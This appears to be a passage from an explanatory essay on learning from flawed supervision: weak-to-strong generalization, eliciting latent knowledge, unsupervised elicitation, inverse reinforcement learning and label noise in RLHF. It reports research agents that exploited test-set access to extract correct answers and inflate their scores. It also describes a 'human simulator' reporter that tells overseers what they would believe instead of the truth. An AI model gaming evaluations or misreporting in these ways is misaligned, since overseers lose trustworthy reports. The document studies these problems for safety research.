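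A ranking separates errors from intentions only if the ranker judges by what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. D-REX replaces that judgement with the assumption that adding noise makes performance worse. This is reasonable for a demonstrator who is mostly right. But if all the demonstrators share a bad habit, noise will sometimes improve an attempt by disrupting the habit, and D-REX will rank that attempt below the original. The reward model may then learn to reward the habit as if it were part of the goal.

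Both methods also assume that whatever made the best demonstrations better will keep helping as the learner does more of it. Suppose tasters rank three loaves, made with no salt, one teaspoon and two teaspoons, and like the saltiest best. A reward model could fit that ranking perfectly by learning that more salt is always better. Unless the ranking also includes a loaf with too much salt, a learner trained to maximise this reward could easily add so much that the bread tastes worse.

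## When a capable model is trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, whose answers does it learn?

Large pretrained models already know a lot about what people want, which can keep them from drawing the wrong conclusion from a few examples. A model that knew how people like their bread, for instance, would probably not conclude from three loaves that more salt is always better. On some tasks, these models also know more than whoever labels their training examples. Such a model could use the labels to work out what the task is and then do it better than the labeller, or it could learn to predict the labeller's answers, including the mistakes.

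Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed an experiment to find out which happens. They were thinking of a future in which people have to train models whose work they can't reliably check, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to half of the questions in a dataset. This is the weak supervisor.
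2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or half. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

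### Better than the supervisor, but not free of its errors

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The stronger students nearly always beat their weaker supervisors, but how much better they did depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Letting the student trust its own confident answers |
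| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some closer pairs | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers |

The last row is the most worrying for chatbots because developers train them with reward models of this kind. The "correct" labels in that task were also people's choices, so even the ceiling model was only a good predictor of human raters. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

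The students did copy some errors. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding that peak requires correct answers to check against.

Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. For example, if a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 70% of the time, they must agree on a wrong label at least 10% of the time. The supervisor is wrong 40% of the time, so the student has copied at least a quarter of its errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

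To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues changed what the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as a firm yes (1) or no (0), and α is its weight. For the largest students, α rose from zero to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels had the most influence at the start. Once α reaches 0.75, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% but the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training pushes the student away from the supervisor's label.

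With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median share on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also relied on knowing that half the right answers were "yes", which was true of these datasets but often won't be true elsewhere. The research group EleutherAI later tried several changes to the training method, and only a loss of this type showed possible signs of helping consistently.

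### Errors the student can predict

Burns and colleagues also kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and varied the kind of error. In one test, the student was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activity, and the supervisor was the same kind of classifier but read only part of that activity. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

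They then combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the random errors were added. It had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones, much as the models trained on weak players' chess games did.

In the most extreme test, every question ended with the supervisor's label, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", so the student could easily copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the loss that favours the student's own answers, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

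### Why a student might fail to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student corrects a wrong label when copying it would mean getting too many other answers wrong. Their example is a crude rule for film reviews, which labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule would wrongly label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive and correctly label "a horrible waste of two hours" negative, though the two mean much the same. A student that treats them alike must give both the same label, and that label will usually be the right one if the rule labels most similar reviews correctly.

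This works only if the student represents the two reviews similarly. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule exactly. Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student got at most 4% wrong in five training runs. On positive reviews, where the theory predicted that correction might fail, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student up to 35%. The student could also classify reviews that contained neither word, which the rule could not.

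Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student gains when the task is to predict a number. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, and call the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's the misfit. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

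The student's squared error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels. For example, suppose everything the student could learn lies on a straight line that includes the truth, and the supervisor is 3 units along the line from the truth and 4 units off to the side. Training moves the student to the point on the line nearest the supervisor, which is 3 units from the truth. The student copies all of the supervisor's error along the line but none of the error to the side, which it can't express. The supervisor's squared error is 25, the misfit is 16 and the student's squared error is 9.

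A supervisor 4 units along the line and 3 to the side would be just as inaccurate, but its student would have an error of 16. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for students of this kind, a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how useful it is. The most accurate supervisor may be the wrong one to learn from if the student can represent all of its errors.

The inequality assumes that the student can represent the truth, that it finds the closest possible fit to the labels, and that any blend of two functions it can learn is also learnable. The last assumption holds if training changes only a network's final layer, but may not hold if training changes the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and partly relaxes that assumption, but adds an error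 term. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other theories explain the student's gain over its supervisor by heavier regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, or by stopping training early.

A student may disagree with its supervisor because the student is wrong, so disagreement doesn't prove improvement. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisor's answers are the same in both, and so are the student's, but the correct answers differ. As a result, the student beats its supervisor in one case and does worse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can tell the cases apart, but some correct labels can.

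### What the student brings with it

Krestnikov's small models learned arithmetic from scratch, and nothing in their training favored the right answers over those of an equally common false rule. A pretrained student may already represent the difference between sound and faulty solutions, so the labels mainly have to indicate which distinction matters.

A student can have this knowledge without having seen the task before. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for a student that had learned from unlabeled images. AlexNet got 56.6% right and the student got 64.2%. The student got 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling.

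A student model can also represent correct answers that it doesn't output. On some of the language tasks, the researchers trained a probe to predict the correct answers from the original model's internals, and it scored 72%. After they fine-tuned the model on the weak labels, a new probe scored 78%, noticeably better than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though its output still repeated some of the labels' errors.

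### The human simulator and the direct translator

A model that represents both what is true and what its supervisor would say could report either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses a model trained to predict what cameras will show. The model's internal activity may carry information that the pictures don't, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. Suppose a camera is pointed at a diamond. A second component, the reporter, reads the first model's activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter is trained on labels from people who have watched the footage.

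Two very different reporters could fit those labels:

- A direct translator reports what the first model represents as true.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and reports that.

If people judge all 1,000 training scenes correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator both match every label, so the labels don't distinguish between them. But suppose that in ten of the scenes a thief has taken the diamond and stuck a photograph of it over the lens, and people label those scenes "still there". The simulator then matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training favours the simulator. More labels from the same people would strengthen that preference. Removing the ten scenes would restore the tie, but people can't tell from the footage which ten to remove.

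The labellers believed these wrong answers, so recovering what they meant to write would not correct the mistakes. They would want the true answer, but nothing in their labels shows this preference.

Because both reporters fit the labels equally well, the outcome depends on which one is easier for training to find, and that could be the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the first model's internal activity. A reporter could earn this reward by using that activity as a source of random numbers to choose which of the situations a person would think possible to describe. Its answers would then depend more on the activity without being any more accurate. This argument concerns what training allows and does not show that real models become human simulators.

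### Labels without a supervisor

One way to avoid copying a supervisor is to do without its labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training examples, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). To mark maths solutions as true or false, for example, it works like this:

1. The software gives a few solutions, typically eight, random labels.
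2. It picks another solution and gives it the label that the model finds more likely in view of the existing labels.
3. It resolves contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true.
4. It keeps the new labels if they raise an overall score, and occasionally if they don't, so that the search doesn't get stuck. It then returns to step 2.

The score is higher when the model can predict each label from all the others, and lower when labels contradict each other. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could score well by marking everything true, because those labels would be perfectly predictable even though they would be useless.

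| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

People scored about 60% on the blog posts, so the method brought out an ability that human labellers lacked. The chatbot result is less clear evidence of that, because the test answers were majority votes among four people. It shows that ICM's labels were a better guide to a group's opinion than one person's labels.

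Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored the assistant as highly on average as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains methods like this by treating the pretrained model as a prior. In the "slat" calculation, this would mean keeping the prior and ignoring the word the blogger typed. The result will be good if the prior already favors what the person wants, but it doesn't favor a personal preference for poems that mention the sun.

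Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, show that other features may stand out more than truth. They tested several methods that use no labels, including one that needs less compute than ICM and produces labels about as accurate, and others that learn from correct labels on easy questions. When asked to sort statements from a fact-checking website into true and false, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, such as a set of computer commands that was 99% safe, and when unanswerable political questions were mixed in with the maths. No method was reliable, and combining methods only partly helped.

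### Deciding when to trust the label

A student can estimate how reliable each label is instead of simply copying or ignoring its supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this by training a network on a model's internal activity to predict which weak labels are right. Another method treats the supervisor as a noisy channel. It comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work as research agents on the problem that Burns and colleagues had set.

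In that method, the pretrained student's judgement is the prior, and an error model estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on similar examples. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% probability and answer B 30%, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time on such examples, A scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and B scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so B is more likely, at 63%. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, A is more likely, at 61%. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and the software then uses the improved student to revise them again.

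This recovered 78% of the gap on a set of chat preferences, and the agents' best method recovered 97%. Two human researchers who spent a week tuning earlier methods recovered 23%. But the agents could check their scores on the test data as often as they liked, and sometimes used this to extract the correct answers, so the scores may be inflated. Their best method also worked on maths and coding questions. The noisy-channel method improved accuracy by only half a percentage point, which could be chance, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data. The pretrained model's preferences between answers, which the method uses as its prior, were too weak to correct many of the supervisor's labels.

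### Would it work with human supervisors?

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how well a student would do with human supervisors. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing but has had little practice predicting a small model's errors. Human errors should therefore be easier for it to copy, and the experiments with predictable errors suggest that this would greatly reduce the student's advantage over its supervisor.

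The student's prior also comes largely from text written by people. If the supervisor holds a false belief that is common in that text, a loss that favours the student's confident answers could strengthen the error. ICM's high score on TruthfulQA shows that this need not happen with well-known myths, but the training text also includes debunkings of those myths. It has none for mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

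In the blog-post task, Wen and colleagues gave a model 48 examples labelled by people, but these failed to bring out the model's full ability. Only 53.8% of the labels were right, however, so they carried almost no information about what the task was. Burns and colleagues suggest a better test, in which eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. The errors would be human, and adults could still check the answers.

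## Can preferences be recovered from faulty choices?

We can't check what a person wants against known right answers, as we can with an eight-year-old's sums. Someone who smokes every day may enjoy smoking or may wish they could stop, and a record of how much they smoke fits both.

Researchers who try to infer preferences from behaviour use the noisy-channel formula with new contents. The hidden message is now what the person values, and the error model describes how people turn their values into choices:

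P(values | choices) ∝ P(values) × P(choices | values)

When the choices form a sequence, as in driving a car, inferring the preferences behind them is called inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward from the actions, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds actions that earn a given reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this work with a parallel tradition in economics, notes that many different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

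### How values turn into choices

The standard error model assumes that people usually pick what they value more, but not always:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The number β (beta) sets how reliably choices follow values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the rationality constant. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always takes the better option. It works like the inverse of a language model's temperature, so a high β corresponds to a low temperature.

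Suppose someone values cake 0.85 more than salad. They will take the cake 50% of the time if β is 0, 70% if it is 1, 85% if it is 2 and 99% if it is 5.

We can infer values by working backwards from choices in this model. If a diner chooses cake over salad 70% of the time and β is 1, cake's value is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β is 2, the difference is only about 0.42, but cake still has the higher value.

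Now suppose that the diner prefers salad by 0.5, and that the sight of cake adds a pull of 1.35 towards choosing it. The total is −0.5 + 1.35 = 0.85, so this diner also takes the cake 70% of the time. Without the pull, they would choose salad 62% of the time. Watching a thousand more meals would let us estimate the total very precisely, but not how it divides between preference and pull. An assistant that orders lunch for the diner needs to know the division, because only the first diner prefers cake.

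Observing the diner in a different situation would not settle the matter by itself. Suppose they order a day ahead, with no cake in sight, and choose salad 62% of the time. This could mean that seeing cake pulls them away from what they want. It could also mean that they prefer cake but, a day ahead, like to imagine themselves as someone who eats salad. To choose between these explanations, we have to decide which situation brings out what the person really wants.

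### The same behaviour, opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. They generously assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

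Even so, any values at all are compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. For someone who means to eat well but keeps giving in to cake, the possible explanations include these:

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Health more than cake | Fairly sensibly, with a weakness for cake |
| Doing exactly what they in fact do | Perfectly |
| Avoiding exactly what they in fact do | Perversely, always taking the worst option |
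| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore values |
| The opposite of the first row | By reversing the values, then choosing as in the first row |

Most people would accept only the first row. Scientists often deal with such surpluses of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that it doesn't help:

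1. Any explanation yields the behaviour if a program runs the planner on the values. This takes only a few extra lines, so a description of the behaviour is never much longer than the shortest explanation of it.
2. A few more lines turn a description of the behaviour into the second, third or fourth row. To get the second, for example, the program gives a value of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.
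3. These absurd explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

The sensible explanation is probably much longer because it would have to describe each bias in detail, though this part is a conjecture. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include that difference and many thousands like it.

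The last row of the table does not depend on the conjecture. Its explanation adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are almost equally simple. An observer guided by simplicity alone could conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

The proof has a loophole, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single symbol, but they would need to know that explanation already.

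Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless because it doesn't affect preferences, as when every reward is doubled. Other ambiguity disappears if we watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity about planners remains however many environments we watch people in. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, and that observing behaviour cannot supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

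### Better predictions, worse values

Paul Christiano had made a related argument in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task was to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this easy version of the problem was far from solved.

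Christiano argues that in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces the person. To do better than the person, a system needs an error model to specify which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard, so he calls the error model "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

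In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans show how a wrong model of human error can go unnoticed. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if a few of its details are wrong, its accuracy may drop to 98%, below that of the model with the wrong values.

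They also worked through a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. Each day she can either work, which she dislikes, or relax. A rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day, because waiting gains nothing. After six days of Alice relaxing, a model that assumed rational choice with random noise gave a very high probability that she cared less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally wrote it, the model attributed all her behavior to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A model that allowed for procrastination never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

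Wrong assumptions about what a person knows also lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a system that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a system that assumes they remember them may conclude that they like resetting them.

### Building in known biases

One reply is to write the best-understood biases into the error model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. In a simple version, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person then prefers $100 today (worth 100) to $110 tomorrow (worth 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days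 (worth 3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth 3.23). On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

In a simulated town, a person who plans to eat at a vegetarian café may pass a doughnut shop and give in. Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid the shop. In one test, the person ate doughnuts twice and took the long way round to the café once. Counting choices suggests that the person prefers doughnuts, but a model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour would make little sense for someone who prefers doughnuts.

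Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought that the person preferred the café. Such a small majority hardly confirms the model's answer, but it shows that many people don't simply count choices. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence of a preference for the café rated temptation the best explanation for both the detour and the lapse. Without that evidence, people more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for one particular shop.

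These experiments test whether the model agrees with human judges, not whether it correctly infers the person's preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judges supplied the normative assumption that a detour around temptation is better evidence of someone's values than a lapse is. Many people would accept that assumption, but the three trips cannot prove it.

Later work models other human limitations, and each method handles the one its designers thought of. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. This lets the system infer a goal from actions that fail, as Meltzoff's infants did with the dumbbell. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models behaviour that looks irrational because of poor memory. This might explain the forgotten passwords, though the memory model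 is probably too simple for realistic cases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person behaves the same way throughout, since people get better at things as they go.

### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a system learn people's biases, using a neural network as the planner. Because of the impossibility result, they gave the system some help. One version was first shown tasks along with what the demonstrator wanted. Another started as a perfect planner and was then adjusted to fit the demonstrator, which assumes that people are nearly rational.

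They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrators, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some noisy, in small grid worlds. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred values, as a share of the maximum possible.

| What the system assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The demonstrator is rational with random noise | 80% |
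| The demonstrator is nearly rational, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| Nothing about rationality, but the goals of some tasks are known | 90% |
| Neither | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, this version predicted moves on new maps with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version that started out rational, but the values it inferred were nearly useless. Its score was also the same for all 12 demonstrators, which would make sense if the network had learned to predict their moves without using values at all, as in the fourth row of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations.

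Learning the biases lowered the score. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planning program scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. Better networks could close that gap, but they would still need the extra assumptions.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models' choices to estimate their preferences and decision flaws together. The joint estimate predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone. It also did better than assuming that the models had their intended preferences, even when allowing for flawed decisions. This may mean that the models' preferences differed slightly from the intended ones, but Shah and colleagues' last row is a reason not to rely on predictive accuracy to settle that.

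### When irrational choices reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a person's irrationality can help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer understands it. A perfectly rational diner chooses the cake every time, whether it is better than the salad by 0.1 or by 10. A noisy diner with a β of 1 chooses it about 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequency of errors shows how strongly the diner prefers the cake.

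Other flaws can be informative too. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave each driver one of four sets of preferences, which placed different weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. Watching them removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about their preferences.

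How well an observer can infer preferences from faulty choices depends on whether it knows what kind of bias people have. In Chan and colleagues' study, an observer that wrongly treated biased people as rational apart from random errors could draw worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough to avoid this, even when the observer misjudged how strong the bias was. For example, an observer that knew people were short-sighted did fairly well even with the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

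All of these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, testing such a method on real people would require knowing what they truly value. Researchers could only learn that from what people do or say, and both may reflect the biases in question.

### How much does a slightly wrong choice model cost?

No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can cause arbitrarily large ones. However, their example needs a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring limit:

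expected squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × error in the choice model

The error in the choice model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's behaviour and the model's predictions, and c depends on how sharply behaviour responds to values. Halving the model's error halves the limit. The assumption is roughly that an option never becomes less popular as its value rises. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this plausible assumption fails.

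The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into its model. This is encouraging, but the observer only had to infer the pad's position, which is far simpler than a person's values.

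Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure of distance between values is misleading. Someone who values cake at 0.01 and someone who values it at −0.01 are very close by that measure, yet one wants cake and the other wants to avoid it. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two sets of values rank possible ways of behaving.

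By this measure, a wrong β does no harm if one β applies to all choices, because it scales all the differences equally, as in the cake example. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that instead vary β with the person's expertise or the choice's difficulty. By contrast, even a tiny error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts after a delay, can lead to values almost unrelated to the true ones.

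To see why, suppose an observer thinks that a person values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. Losing 90 points today to gain 100 tomorrow then has a net value of zero, so the observer could assume that the person has an enormous desire for such trades without changing its predictions. But if the person actually values tomorrow's rewards at 91% of today's, each trade is worth one point, and a large enough desire for them would outweigh everything else the person cares about.

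This is a worst case. A sensible prior would give little weight to a strong preference for trades that look worthless, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible values might avoid the problem. The Lunar Lander observer, for instance, considered only possible positions for the landing pad. But the restricted set must still include the true values, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows what they are.

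### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A system can ask people to state their goal instead of inferring it from their behaviour, but *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that people make errors here too. In its example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her instructions give it no penalty, and a robot that follows them literally will drive straight through it.

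Their method treats the stated reward as an observation of the intended one. It assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

Suppose the robot starts out thinking Alice is as likely to mind lava as not. If her test area had no lava, the stated reward would work equally well in both cases, so the odds stay even. If the test area had a short cut through lava and Alice minded, she would have seen the robot take it and changed the reward. If that makes her stated reward 20 times less likely if she minds than if she doesn't, the probability that she minds falls to about 5%.

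Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. We usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. We can learn from what a speaker leaves out only if they had a reason to mention it, and Alice had no reason to mention lava.

In simulations, the robot considered many rewards that Alice might have meant and planned for the worst of them. It mostly avoided lava, even without a sensor designed to detect it, but did less well when it relied on a classifier trained only on familiar kinds of ground. The same caution would make it avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes that Alice is reasonably good at choosing rewards for places she knows and that her errors are independent. If engineers all tend to overlook the same thing in places they have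 tested, the robot will treat the omission as intentional.

### Where the comparison with language breaks down

We can't tell from the probability of "slat" how many writers meant "salt", just as we can't tell from the 70% how much of the diner's behaviour comes from liking cake. In both cases, we need a prior and an error model to separate what people meant or wanted from their mistakes.

Most recipes spell "salt" correctly, so a reader can learn the intended spelling by counting how often each spelling appears. Nobody has a comparable collection of choices that are mostly free of error. If most people who want to avoid cake eat it anyway, counting their choices will make eating cake look like their preference.

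Researchers can also measure speakers' errors by telling them what to say, as in the experiments that Qian and Levy reanalysed. The nearest equivalent for choices is to give people a goal, such as landing on a pad, and see how they miss it. This shows how people fail at tasks set by someone else, but not how much of a diner's taste for cake is temptation, because a diner told to choose salad is no longer choosing what to eat.

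Another option is to ask people what they meant. If a reader asks the blogger "Did you mean salt?", the answer normally settles which word was intended. The answer is itself behaviour, so Christiano's table would already include it, but hardly anyone disputes that writers know which word they meant. People's reports about their own values are less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said they valued, and in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. It isn't obvious whether the answer before or after the argument is the real one.

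Language models may have an advantage in recovering preferences because people write a great deal about choices they regret and mistakes they see others make. A model trained on that text can learn to predict which choices people would call mistakes. That could supply many of the normative assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't provide. But the model would learn these assumptions by imitation, so it would also learn the blind spots that many people share. Someone would still have to decide whose judgements count when people or cultures disagree.

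In some cases there may be nothing to recover, as with the sentence "More students have been to Russia than I have". A person torn between cake and salad may likewise have no settled underlying preference. Christiano suspected that a better science of the mind might show that the question of what people truly value was never well defined, rather than answer it.

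## Do errors in human ratings average out when a model is trained on them?

Chatbot developers usually ask many people to compare pairs of answers, rather than trying to work out what one person values. They train on the results and rely on the raters' mistakes to cancel out. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but mistakes that many raters share remain, and training a chatbot to score well can make them worse.

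### From comparisons to rewards

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a loaf of bread needs two cups of salt and asks for a recipe. One answer corrects the amount, another uses two cups, and a rater picks the one they prefer. A reward model learns from many such picks to give each answer a score. It uses the same formula that T-REX applied to ranked demonstrations, in which the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will pick one answer over the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the Bradley–Terry model. If raters pick the correction 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the correction scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more than the other answer.

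Further training then makes the chatbot's high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### When labels flip at random

Now suppose that a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. An answer that people prefer 80% of the time will win 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the recorded comparisons, which is still a majority but a smaller one.

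| Labels flipped | Recorded wins for the better answer | Difference in score | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6× |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | 4× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 | No number is enough |

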